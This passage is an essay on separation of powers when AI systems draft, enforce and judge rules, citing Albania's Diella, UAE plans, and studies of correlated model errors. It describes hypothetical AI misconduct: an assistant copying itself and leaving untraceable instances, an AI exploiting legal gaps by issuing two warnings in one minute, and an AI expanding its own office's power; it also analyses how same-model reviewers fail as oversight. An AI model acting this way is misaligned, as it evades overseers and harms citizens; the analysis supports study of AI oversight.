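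A supplier can avoid this by making a separate version for the executive, as Anthropic already does for national security work. It can also refuse, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the executive's reaction to that refusal gives other companies a reason to hesitate before refusing.

### Word processors and legal databases

Defenders of a shared supplier can reply that the branches have used the same tools for decades. Judges, agency lawyers and congressional staff write in Microsoft Word and look up cases in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Few people would say this has merged the branches. Sharing software also saves money and makes it easier to exchange documents.

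The comparison holds for dependence on a company. Any software supplier can raise its price, suffer an outage or go out of business, and leave all three branches looking for a replacement. The comparison also holds to some extent for influence on content. Legal databases rank search results and attach editors' summaries to cases, so they affect which precedents a lawyer finds and what she expects a case to say.

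But a judge who doubts a legal database's summary of a case can read the full opinion, while a chatbot's summary of 30,000 comments is useful because nobody is going to read them all. Unlike a chatbot, Word does not suggest what a regulation is for, and updating it will not change whether the regulation seems to exceed the statute. Goodwin and Salem note that people tend to accept AI recommendations even when they know the AI may be wrong, so offices are likely to hand over more decisions over time.

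Congress has also refused to share a source of advice with the president when the advice affected their disputes. In 1974 it set up the Congressional Budget Office because it did not want to depend on the president's budget office for its figures. A chatbot that summarises a regulation for an oversight committee is more like a budget office than a word processor, so Congress should choose the model with the same care.

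### The ideal most affected

In the heat-break example, functions remain separate because the department makes the rule, the committee oversees it and the court judges the lawsuit. Persons also remain formally separate, and no incompatibility rule is broken, because the supplier holds no public office and no official holds two. The department lawyer, the committee aide and the law clerk still have different interests, careers and legal liabilities. Of the four marks of a distinct office-holder, only their own judgment is at risk, and each of them can keep it by reading the roofers' letters themselves.

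Checks and balances are more vulnerable. The committee keeps its full power to question the secretary, and the court keeps its full power to set the rule aside. But officials who have Madison's means and motive to resist another branch must also notice when they need to. Nicaragua's judges and deputies could see what Ortega was doing but had too much to lose by opposing him. The senators in the example are free to oppose the secretary and may be eager to, but they may not notice the problem because the summary they read leaves out the ladders.

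## Copies of one AI model in separate offices

In the heat-break example, the lawyer, the aide and the clerk were three people who used the same chatbot. Suppose instead that copies of one model do the work and the people in each office only sign. A city wants to let food stalls trade in the evening. One copy drafts a rule that stalls must close at eleven, a second reads complaints and issues fines, and a third decides appeals. The rule exempts corner pitches, which all belong to the mayor's cousin. The second copy could notice that it fines everyone except him, and the third could notice when a dumpling seller complains about this.

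The city has kept the three functions in three offices. Whether separate persons also hold those offices depends partly on how many AIs are working in them.

### One AI or three

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow home internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and send out smaller models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs list a copy that nobody can trace, and the smaller models no longer exist. Deciding who is to blame requires first deciding how many AIs there were.

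| What counts as one AI | AIs in the city's three offices | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A set of parameters | One | Each office may give it different instructions and files |
| A running instance | Three, or thousands if each complaint starts a new one | An instance may end with its task |
| A role, made up of instructions and records | Three | Whoever edits the instructions can change the role |
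| An entry in a legal register | As many as the city registers | One owner can register several |

Arbel and his co-authors prefer to count agents by their goals. They define an agent as anything that pursues a fairly coherent set of aims, whether it consists of one instance or a swarm. To explain why, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty has done, and the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

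By this test, the city may have one agent or three. If each copy cares only that the stalls run smoothly, no matter which copy makes that happen, the copies are like the second pair of twins. If each cares about doing its own office's work well, they are more like three officials. Finding out which is hard, because researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals from its parameters, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

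Arbel and colleagues ask whom the law should punish, and they take no position on whether AIs are persons. The city can also leave that question open. It wants separate people in its offices because a second person brings the four marks of a distinct office-holder: separate judgment, interests, tenure and liability. It can ask whether a second copy of a model brings them too.

### Albania's AI minister

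The law usually settles who may hold an office before these questions come up. Delaware, whose company law governs many large American firms, requires company directors to be natural persons. The US Constitution sets minimum ages for presidents, senators and representatives.

Albania has come close to making an exception. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister tasked with ending corruption in public contracts (Ta Nea, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026). Diella had started as a chatbot on the government's services website. The state's IT agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Rama said Diella would award every public tender, but the Greek news site Reporter noted that the government had given no details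 of how humans would oversee it.

The new title did not make Diella answerable for anything. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice it uses, sued for €1 million, saying that she had agreed to appear only as the website's assistant. According to Newsit, another Greek site, her suit names the cabinet, Rama, a private company and the IT agency, but not Diella. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella's operation immediately but let the case go ahead. In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania was the first country to introduce such an "instrument", as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. An instrument acts for whoever uses it, so on this description the power still belongs to Rama's government.

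The three people who sign for the city's offices are likewise its legal office-holders, so the separation of persons formally survives. But if they sign whatever they receive, only the copies can provide any real restraint.

### Liability, tenure and interests

O'Keefe (2026) points out in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that AI systems, unlike human staff, would not fear prosecution, worry about their reputation after leaving government, or have crises of conscience.

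Arbel and colleagues think the law could give AIs something to lose. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by identified humans but run by AIs. It could hold money and computing power, and it would act only when an AI presented its digital certificate. AIs need these resources to achieve almost any goal, so those running an A-corp would avoid conduct that might cost it damages and would be careful to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

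The city could give each copy its own A-corp and budget, so that the appeals copy would lose money for upholding an unlawful exemption. The proposal is less convincing here than in business, because an appeals office has no competitors and the city would have to refill its budget to keep it open. It also depends on the copy caring about its own A-corp. If the copy were content for the fines copy to prosper instead, fining the appeals office would be like punishing Anna. Keeping liability on the human who signs is more dependable, provided she has time to read what she signs.

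A copy's tenure depends on who may change its instructions, files or model. James II dismissed judges to get different opinions. The city can switch off one copy and leave the others running, but a replacement copy will give the mayor the same opinion unless he changes the instructions, files or model. If the mayor's IT department can edit the appeals copy's instructions, that copy is no more secure than James's judges were.

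The developer can also change the model in all three offices at once. Arbel and colleagues compare such changes to the ship of Theseus, which its crew repaired plank by plank until nothing of the original was left. After enough new parameters and instructions, a different official may be deciding appeals without anyone having dismissed the old one.

O'Keefe's proposal for the federal government would help with this. Congress would ban AI in certain dangerous uses, such as criminal investigation, unless it had approved the specific system by statute, through a process like Senate confirmation of senior officials. The approval could list which later changes the executive may and may not make. O'Keefe admits that a gridlocked Congress may handle the task badly. But a similar city rule, letting only the council change the appeals copy, would give that copy something close to tenure.

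Rama has argued that having no interests is an advantage. He told the *New York Times* that technology "has no friends" and does not accept coffee or fear reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where fair dealings are hard. An AI with no relatives would be harder to bribe than most officials, but its operators still have interests. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella over alleged bid-rigging. Even if an AI replaces the person who awards contracts, other people can still influence the award.

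Without interests, the copies also lack the ambition for one's own office that Madison relied on. In principle, identical copies could have this ambition, because a goal can refer to whoever has it. Philosophers call such goals indexical. For example, two politicians who each want power for themselves have the same ambition but opposed interests. Similarly, if developers trained a model to care about the standing of whatever office it served, the copy in the appeals office and the copy in the fines office would have opposed interests despite having the same parameters. This is probably undesirable, because an AI that fights to protect its office may also fight to enlarge it.

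### Three reviewers with one judgment

The loss of separate judgment is easier to calculate. Suppose that any one reviewer fails to notice the cousin's exemption one time in ten. If three reviewers make unrelated mistakes, all of them miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Now suppose that with probability *c* the three share one judgment, so that they all notice or all miss it together, and that otherwise they judge independently. The probability that all three miss it is then

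0.1*c* + 0.001(1 − *c*).

| *c* | Probability that all three miss | Missed out of 10,000 abuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.00199 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.0109 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 0.0604 | 604 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

If the three offices share a judgment in only one case out of a hundred, twice as many abuses get through as when they judge independently. When *c* is 0.6, two reviewers miss 640 abuses out of 10,000, three miss 604, and a hundred would still miss 600. When *c* is 1, the second and third offices catch no additional abuses. Shared judgment also makes the system easier to exploit, since a cousin who finds wording that gets past one copy can expect it to get past the others.

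The city would not have to guess at *c*. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which asks how much more often two judges are right or wrong together than chance would explain. Two unrelated reviewers who are each right nine times in ten will both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so chance alone makes them match in 82 per cent. Error consistency is

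(observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match).

If the two match in 92.8 per cent of cases, the result is 0.108 / 0.18, or 0.6. For any two reviewers in the table, this result equals *c*, because their observed match is *c* plus (1 − *c*) times the chance match. The city could therefore estimate *c* by giving two copies old cases whose right outcomes it already knows.

The arithmetic overstates the risk of a repeated mistake in one respect, because it treats the three offices as answering the same question. The drafting copy works only from a text, while the appeals copy also receives evidence from the dumpling seller, who knows who owns the corner pitches. When an injured person can present her own evidence, the last reviewer is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake, as with the roofers' lawyer in the heat-break example.

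### What the tests found

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they compared answers only on the questions both got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers.

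When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance. On the second, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Two closely related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer in 97 per cent of such cases. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so in more than 99 per cent, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between those two.

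This 60 per cent is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, and it is a different measure from the 0.6 in the table. It still matters for the city because an appeal partly compares answers. If the fines copy and the appeals copy misread the rule in different ways, the conflict may alert the human who signs, but if they misread it in the same way, the second decision looks like confirmation of the first.

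Both studies tested what happens when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used each company's strongest model as the judge and treated its own answers as the answer key. The judges gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. They also marked down models better than themselves, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

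Goel and colleagues asked 39 models to answer 8,707 difficult questions in their own words. Nine judge models then marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity with a refined version of error consistency that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. This partly reflected real quality, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves, but the link remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Chinese Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Meta model 67 per cent, although the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Meta model 51.

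A copy that hears appeals against fines issued by another copy is like a judge hearing a relative's case, except that the two copies are even closer than relatives. It could uphold a bad fine without any loyalty to the other copy, because the fine would look right to it.

Goel and colleagues say that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from a dispute over a food stall, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are much more accurate, but their remaining mistakes may not be more independent. Both studies found that more capable models had more similar errors, and Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models even when they compared only models from different developers.

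Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications to firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If twenty firms ranked people at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, and the share was much higher when all firms used the same model. Some of those people may have been poor candidates. But one of Waldron's reasons for dividing power is that if one office turns a citizen away, she can try another, and a second try helps her less when both offices have ranked her with the same model.

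### Chang's three branches

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) describes a system, modelled on the three branches of government, that checks the language of AI-written text. A language model acts as the executive and produces the text. DIKE, named after the Greek goddess of justice, acts as the legislature and sets limits on emotional tone. ERIS, named after the goddess of discord, acts as the judiciary and challenges DIKE's corrections, for instance when a correction ignores cultural differences or amounts to censorship.

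To build DIKE, Chang had GPT-4 rewrite 54 love letters and poems in tones ranging from despair to joy and list the emotions in each version. DIKE then compared new letters with these profiles. On 24 letters set aside for testing, it classified the tone correctly 11.3 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt. Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Google's Gemini refused to process it.

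Chang calls the three components independent, but the test gives little support for that. GPT-4 wrote the examples DIKE learned from and helped set the correct answers, which were averages of ratings by GPT-4, Gemini and five students. If GPT-4 were also the executive, DIKE, the legislature, would have learned its standards from the model it was meant to restrain.

In the judicial check, DIKE defends its correction and ERIS attacks it because their instructions assign them those sides. The debate starts at a "contentiousness" level of 90 per cent. The program divides this by 1.2 before every round and stops once it falls below 10 per cent, after twelve rounds. Both sides then make closing remarks, and if they still disagree, human moderators decide. Chang gives no figures for how well this check works.

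*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), which presents the same three roles, describes disagreement as "a mechanism for refinement". That suits a system for improving a paragraph, but a court that had to become more agreeable on a schedule would be a poor check, because a judge may need to hold out as firmly in the last round as in the first. The referral to human moderators is closer to what Madison had in mind, since it lets a disagreement stop a decision until someone outside the dispute has looked at it.

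### Making copies disagree

Defenders of the city's arrangement can reply that the three copies need not run in the same way. For example, the city could tell the appeals copy to assume that every fine is wrong and to look for the reason. This should help with mistakes that a copy can recognise once it looks for them, and the cousin's exemption may well be one. But the copy will still miss mistakes that it cannot recognise even when it looks for them. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a model's prompts or its degree of randomness did not make the computer code it wrote as varied as the human-written code it had learned from.

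Giving the copies different information is a stronger remedy. The appeals copy might have a register of who owns each pitch that the drafting copy never saw. The two would then have different grounds for their decisions despite having the same parameters, and the appeals copy could catch mistakes caused by missing facts, as many administrative mistakes are. The city would have to keep the records separate, though, and its IT department will be tempted to merge them for efficiency.

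The city could also buy its models from different companies. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends combining several models for important decisions, which it calls "ensemble governance". Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would help less than buyers might hope. Coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models shared a wrong answer by only about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on the other, so models from different companies still shared most of their wrong answers to the same extent. Even so, 42 or 60 per cent is far better than the 97 per cent for the two related Meta models, and the rate for identical copies would presumably be closer to 97.

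Using different models may also reduce accuracy. In the hiring simulation, firms did best at finding strong candidates when they all used the newest models, although those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. Three identical copies that each miss one abuse in a thousand would catch as many abuses as three independent reviewers who each miss one in ten. If a city has access to such a model, requiring three weaker ones instead could let more abuses through. But the city would first need to know that the error rate is that low, and another copy of the same model is a poor check because it would miss the same abuses.

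Human officials also share judgments. A drafter, an inspector and a hearing officer may have attended the same law school, and Ming censors had learned their idea of good government from the same books as the officials they accused. Goel and colleagues mention evidence that human recruiters prefer applicants whose skills resemble their own. So *c* is above zero for people as well, though it is probably lower than for AI models. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which different models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's did. The gap may be smaller in adjudication, because a profession that trains its members to reason alike may be less varied than the public.

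The city could settle the question for its own offices by giving the three officials the same past cases as the copies. If the officials shared as many mistakes as the copies do, the remaining argument for keeping them would be that each has her own career and reputation to lose and can be jailed.

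## One AI system for making, enforcing and judging rules

A city that uses copies of one model in three offices still keeps the offices separate. A government could go further and have a single AI system write the rules, look for breaches and decide disputes. The closest real plan for this is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### The Emirati plan

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its own General Secretariat. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, described a national database that would link federal and local laws to court rulings, executive procedures and public services. The government expected AI to cut the time it takes to make a law by up to 70 per cent, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE Cabinet approves AI powered legislative system*.

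The General Secretariat of the Cabinet (2025) gave officials more detail that May, listing aims that included "immediately enforcing" laws through a direct connection to government databases. In January 2026 the secretariat published a white paper with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an AI company in the G42 group. The paper proposed a "digital twin", a live digital model of the country's regulations that would suggest amendments, simulate their effects and connect to enforcement and the courts (WAM, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026).

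Together, these documents cover making, enforcing and judging rules. But the government has promised that human legislators will approve and issue every regulation, and that people will decide "at every critical point from data to decision". A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks this wording suggests kill switches and audit trails.

Much less exists today. In November 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that the government was still developing the system and hoped to offer it to public bodies, legislators and lawyers the following year, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. The Abu Dhabi courts have a separate AI platform, announced in July 2026. Gulf News' *UAE unveils world’s first fully integrated AI-powered judicial platform* presented it as launched, but Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026*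 reported that officials expected a first phase in September and a rollout over 18 months.

| Project | What it should do | Latest known stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory intelligence system | Find gaps in the law, draft rules, follow enforcement, measure effects | In development, November 2026 | Specialists review drafts; human legislators approve |
| Abu Dhabi judicial platform | Analyse case files, find precedents, help draft documents | First phase due September 2026 | Judges |
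| Autonomous AI in federal government | Handle half of sectors, services and operations | Target for 2028 | Not settled for each service |

Separate bodies run the legislative and judicial projects, so the UAE does not have a single AI system for all three functions. But the Cabinet has wide influence. Its office designs the legislative system. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which runs national data platforms and checks that federal bodies comply with its standards, reports to the Cabinet, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. The chairman of Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's deputy prime minister.

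Al Hammadi described an AI agent that processes an application for a trade licence and issues the licence. She said the faster procedure must still treat applicants fairly, and let them find out which body is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. In her example people step in after the decision, so whether it keeps the promise about human decisions depends on whether a trade licence counts as a "critical point". Revoking a licence is a harder test of that promise than granting one, because the holder may lose their livelihood.

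### A shopkeeper and eighty litres of paint thinner

Suppose a woman runs a hardware shop on the ground floor of a block of flats. After a fire elsewhere, the city forbids shops under flats to store more than 50 litres of paint thinner. The penalty is the loss of the shop's licence. A supplier's records show that she bought 80 litres in one delivery. In fact the driver left 40 litres at her shop and took the other 40 straight to a builder who had ordered through her. Only the builder's paper receipt shows this.

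If three human institutions handle the case, the city council debates the limit, publishes it in January and brings it into force in April. An inspector notices the invoice in May and proposes to withdraw the licence. A tribunal hears the shopkeeper's case in September, and the builder confirms her story. She keeps her licence, but she has spent the summer worrying and has to pay a lawyer.

A staged AI system does all this work itself, but in a fixed order. It publishes the limit in January and waits until April. When it finds the invoice, it sends the shopkeeper a notice that cites the rule and the evidence and invites her to reply. Her reply can change the result. The system cannot amend the rule while her case is open, and it keeps a record of each stage. She sends a photograph of the receipt, the builder confirms it, and the system closes the case within two days.

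A one-step AI system estimates the fire risk from deliveries, fire maps, old fines and neighbours' complaints instead of applying a 50-litre limit. It cancels the licence when the estimate passes a threshold that changes as new data arrive. The shopkeeper gets a message telling her to close, perhaps with a well-written explanation.

| | Three human institutions | Staged AI system | One-step AI system |
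|---|---|---|---|
| When does she learn the rule? | Three months before it applies | Three months before it applies | Never |
| When can she reply? | Before the tribunal decides | Before the system decides | After losing the licence, if at all |
| Who can refuse to proceed? | Inspector, tribunal | Nobody outside the system, unless the law adds someone | Nobody outside the system, unless the law adds someone |
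| Who can change the procedure? | The council, by a public vote | Whoever holds the permissions | Whoever holds the permissions |

### Can one system keep the functions apart?

The one-step system fails to separate functions, because nobody could identify where it made a rule, found a fact or chose a penalty. Other shopkeepers can learn from her case only that something was wrong with her shop.

People wanted decisions made in one step long before AI. Waldron describes French people of Montesquieu's time who were tired of endless legal procedure and wished for a judge who could see straight to the heart of a matter. He argues that they would have got lazy, unthinking rulings instead of the wisdom of Solomon. An AI system's rulings need not have this fault, and if its estimates predicted fires much better than a 50-litre limit, its defenders would have a serious argument. They would still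 have to explain how the shopkeeper could have kept her licence. She can use a limit to decide what to do with her next delivery, but she can't use a score that moves with her neighbours' complaints in the same way. The city could publish the scores in advance, with advice on how to lower them, but that would turn the one-step system into a staged one.

The staged system gives her most of what Waldron asks of articulated governance: a rule she could have followed, and a hearing before any penalty. It also resembles his ruler who holds every power but keeps the powers separate in thought. Waldron conceded that such a ruler is likely to slide back into mixing them, which raises the question of whether a machine would too.

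A human ruler slides back partly because he is angry or has something to gain, and partly because he can repeal any law that gets in his way. Software can deal with part of this. The program that decides the shopkeeper's case can be denied permission to edit the rule, so that it can't lower the limit to 30 litres when she produces her receipt. But somebody can still grant that permission. If the mayor can do it alone, he is in the same position as Hobbes's sovereign, and the system's consistency protects the shopkeeper only for as long as he likes. Waldron's concession then applies in full, but it loses much of its force if the mayor needs the consent of people who do not answer to him.

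Even with the permissions locked, one system may carry its thinking from one stage into another. Suppose the tins stood on the pavement for an hour, and the shopkeeper argues that nobody would call this storing them. A court would ask what the published word means to its readers. A system that drafted the rule may instead rely on what the rule was drafted to achieve. Rousseau, whom Waldron quotes, saw why this is tempting, since whoever makes the law "knows better than any one else how it should be executed". He still thought lawmakers should not turn from general questions to particular cases. The city could keep the drafting notes away from the hearing stage, but it would be harder to remove errors that the stages share because they run on the same model.

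A single AI system could also change rules too often. Waldron wants the use of power slowed down, and he wants new rules to have time to "settle in" while people arrange their lives around them. The UAE hopes to shorten law-making from months to weeks. These aims are compatible, because a government can draft a rule in a week and still wait three months before enforcing it. But if the system keeps changing the limit as fire data come in, from 50 litres to 45 and then to 60, no limit will last long enough for the shopkeeper to plan her shelves around it.

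Locke's argument does not support the staged system. He expected lawmakers to write mild laws because they would go home and live under them. An AI system owns no shop and cannot lose a licence, so no arrangement of its stages will give it that reason for mildness. It might simulate a 50-litre limit and predict that thirty small shops would close, but it would not have the personal reason to avoid this that a lawmaker who owned one of the shops would have.

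If human legislators approve each rule, as the UAE promises, Locke's tie can apply to them, provided they live under the rules themselves and cannot make the system pass over their own shops. In an automated government, then, Locke's separation should be between the people who approve the rules and the people who can instruct the system about enforcement.

### Officials who only sign

Suppose the law requires a person to sign every licence withdrawal. If the system finishes 3,000 cases a week and one official signs them all in a 40-hour week, she has 48 seconds for each. She has the legal marks of a separate office-holder, since she has her own career and can be sued, but she has no time to form her own judgment.

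The city could use her time better. If one shopkeeper in twenty disputes the facts and she reads only those 150 cases, she has 16 minutes for each, which is enough to read a builder's receipt. She should look at the shopkeeper's evidence before she sees the draft decision, so that the draft does not sway her. This would not help people who did not reply because they were ill or did not understand the notice, so somebody would also have to look at a sample of the undisputed cases.

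A signature has some value even when the signer has read nothing, because the shopkeeper can name the signer in a complaint. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI agents could act for a government online without anyone being able to trace the act to it, whereas people can usually verify that a human being is a federal officer. Al Hammadi's condition that applicants can find out who is responsible deals with the same problem. But an official who takes the blame for a decision she could not have examined is a poor safeguard, because she cannot recognise the unlawful withdrawals she has reason to refuse.

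Having different people sign off on the rule, the enforcement and the appeal would satisfy any ban on one person holding more than one of these roles. But the three signatories would add little if they all relied on the AI system's summaries. Separation of persons is restored only where a signatory has time to review the decision, evidence from outside the system, and a job that does not depend on agreeing with it.

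### Who could refuse

The three human institutions learn about the shop in different ways. The inspector can walk in and count the tins, the tribunal hears the builder, and councillors get complaints from other shopkeepers. In response, the inspector may drop the case, the tribunal may reject it, and the council may repeal the rule.

In the staged system, the hearing can reverse the enforcement stage, which matters a great deal to the shopkeeper. But this is still one body correcting itself, so to create a check in Madison's sense, the law would have to give an outsider the power to refuse, for example by letting a human court suspend any withdrawal.

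That court would need information from outside the system. A perfect record of every stage would show that the system read the invoice, cited the right rule and sent the notice on time. If the shopkeeper had lost the receipt and failed to reply, the record would not reveal the mistake. Judges would need to be able to question the builder and examine the supplier's data themselves.

They would also need time. If the system outpaces the courts, O'Keefe and colleagues point out, people have to seek compensation afterwards, which is harder to get and may not repair the damage. A shopkeeper who loses her licence may lose her lease before a judge reads her application. If licence withdrawals took effect only after two weeks, the court would have a chance to act, but a dangerous shop would also keep trading during that time. An exception for emergencies would cover the worst cases, and the court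 should be able to review its use.

The right to change the system matters more than any single refusal. O'Keefe proposes requiring congressional approval for the executive's riskiest AI systems. The president would have to submit a technical description, test results and a list of who may use the system and for what. Congress could set its approval to expire on a fixed date or to become void if the executive broke the conditions. Officials and suppliers who wilfully used an unapproved system would face penalties. Congress would also have its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that neither party had to rely on the executive's account of its own systems.

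O'Keefe proposed this scheme for criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and similar work, and would exempt many agencies. It probably wouldn't cover shop licences. But a city could adopt a small version by requiring the council's consent to any change in the system's stages. Security fixes could go ahead without a vote, as O'Keefe suggests for federal systems.

### The case for a single system

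Supporters of AI in government usually promise speed and consistency. The General Secretariat of the Cabinet points to the growing number of regulations in the UAE, some redundant or overlapping, and hopes that a single map of the law will expose the conflicts. Gulf News reports that the Abu Dhabi platform is expected to shorten lawsuits and make the application of legal principles more consistent. These are forecasts, mostly from the governments and companies involved.

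But the promises are plausible for the shopkeeper. Two shops with the same invoice would get the same answer whichever inspector was on duty. A hearing that costs the city almost nothing could be open to every trader, including those who cannot pay a lawyer or close for a day. O'Keefe and colleagues are mostly worried about AI in the executive, but they say that none of them wants it kept out of public administration altogether, and some would give it a large role. They also ask whether legal AI tools could help citizens enforce their rights.

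The best argument for a staged system is that it could follow the stages more faithfully than officials have. Pennsylvania's assembly passed bills without first printing them for the public. The House of Representatives voted against Jagdish Chadha before printing the resolution. Nicaragua's government treated a constitutional amendment as law a year before the required second vote. In each case the people in charge knew the procedure and skipped it. A program that could not start a stage until it had completed the previous one would have stopped all three.

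Those assemblies and governments would have controlled the program and could have ordered their engineers to remove the obstacle, but they would have had to give the order. Pennsylvania's censors met after seven years and had to piece the breaches together from the assembly's papers. If the system automatically published every change to its own procedure, an opposition newspaper could report the breach the same afternoon. This could help in a country where bad publicity can still hurt politicians, but it would not help much in Nicaragua, where the government has exiled or jailed the people who might complain.

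Consistency can also harm people. If the system always treats a supplier's invoice as proof of storage, every shopkeeper in the same position gets the same wrong decision. Human inspectors would not all make the same mistake, so some of those shopkeepers would be judged correctly. But a uniform mistake is easier to find and to correct for everyone at once, if someone outside the system is looking for it.

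### Systems that follow the law

The main argument against a single system is that whoever controls it controls every stage. O'Keefe argues that a wicked official can do only limited damage, but one AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, so designing it would be at least as important as choosing a department's head.

O'Keefe's earlier remedy was law-following AI, in which government systems should be designed to obey the law and not merely the officials who use them. If the mayor wanted to close the hardware shop because its owner's brother had campaigned against him, a merely obedient system would close it. A law-following system would refuse every time, without needing courage, because the owner has broken no rule.

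In his 2026 article, O'Keefe accepts that this is not enough, because the law will always have gaps, a capable AI system will be good at finding them, and exploiting them is legal by definition. If a rule said that a shop may lose its licence after two warnings, the system could send both in the same minute at three in the morning. A published rule, a hearing and a complete record would not prevent this, since all three can be in order even when the warnings give the shop no chance to respond.

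O'Keefe proposes looking for something like good character as well as obedience to rules. Companies already try to train AI systems to have good character, using documents that combine a few fixed prohibitions with general descriptions of good conduct. O'Keefe doubts that a legislature could define good character in a statute, though he thinks it could judge a particular system, much as senators consider a nominee's past conduct. But senators know roughly what to expect of a person with a thirty-year career, whereas an AI system may come before them with a few months of tests, many of them run by the people who want it approved.

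Character would also have to prevent unfair choices about whom to investigate. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines government and commercial data to find crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions, and warns that a malicious government could aim it at opponents while ignoring allies. A mayor could do the same with shops. Suppose one shop in ten exceeds the storage limit at some time in the year. If the mayor has the system examine the 200 shops whose owners gave money to his rivals, it will find about twenty real breaches. Those owners will lose their licences under a published rule and after a fair hearing, while his own donors go on trading.

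Fixed stages do not prevent this abuse, because the unfairness comes before the first notice. The city could require the system to check every shop or to pick shops at random, and let an auditor confirm that it does. Human inspectors can be selective too, but a mayor would need many of them to cooperate, and some might reveal the scheme.

Law-following AI gives even less protection when the same system also makes the law. If the shopkeeper has not broken the 50-litre limit, the mayor can have the system draft a ban on selling paint thinner within 20 metres of a school, knowing that hers is the only shop that close to one. The ban names nobody, but once it is in force, even the most scrupulous law-following system will close her shop. Obedience to law restrains rulers only if they cannot easily change the law. A government that relied on law-following AI for enforcement and judging would therefore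 have a particular reason to keep law-making in other hands, and the people who approve the rules would need time to check whom a general-sounding rule will affect.

### What depends on who controls the system

Two of these findings hold no matter who is in charge. A one-step system gives the shopkeeper no rule to follow, and an AI lawmaker has no stake in its own laws. But whether the fixed stages stay fixed, and whether anybody can stop a wrongful withdrawal, depends almost entirely on who holds the permissions.

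| Who can change the system | How the stages could disappear | Who can stop a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor alone | By his order, perhaps overnight | Only officials the mayor can dismiss |
| The city council alone | By a public vote | The council, which also approved the rule |
| The supplier alone | Through an update that the city may not notice | Nobody the voters chose |
| The council for changes, with a court able to suspend decisions and an auditor holding the records | By a vote that the auditor publishes | The court, on the shopkeeper's application |

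Pennsylvania's experience shows the risk of letting the council act alone, since an elected assembly that controls enforcement will do favours for its friends. The council alone is still safer than the mayor alone because it has to vote in public.

Split control is the only arrangement in the table that offers more than publicity. It applies the three ideals to the people who control the AI system. One body changes the rules, and another can suspend their use against a particular person. The two bodies have different members, and neither can do the other's work. The AI system may then run every stage of an ordinary case without the power to alter any of them.

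Split control is slower and costs more. Every change to the procedure has to wait for a council meeting, and the court and the auditor need staff who understand the system. Most people with that knowledge will prefer to work for the department or the supplier that runs it. O'Keefe's separate research office for Congress is a response to this shortage at the national level. A city council without a similar office would struggle to tell a security fix from a change of policy, and might approve whatever the engineers sent.
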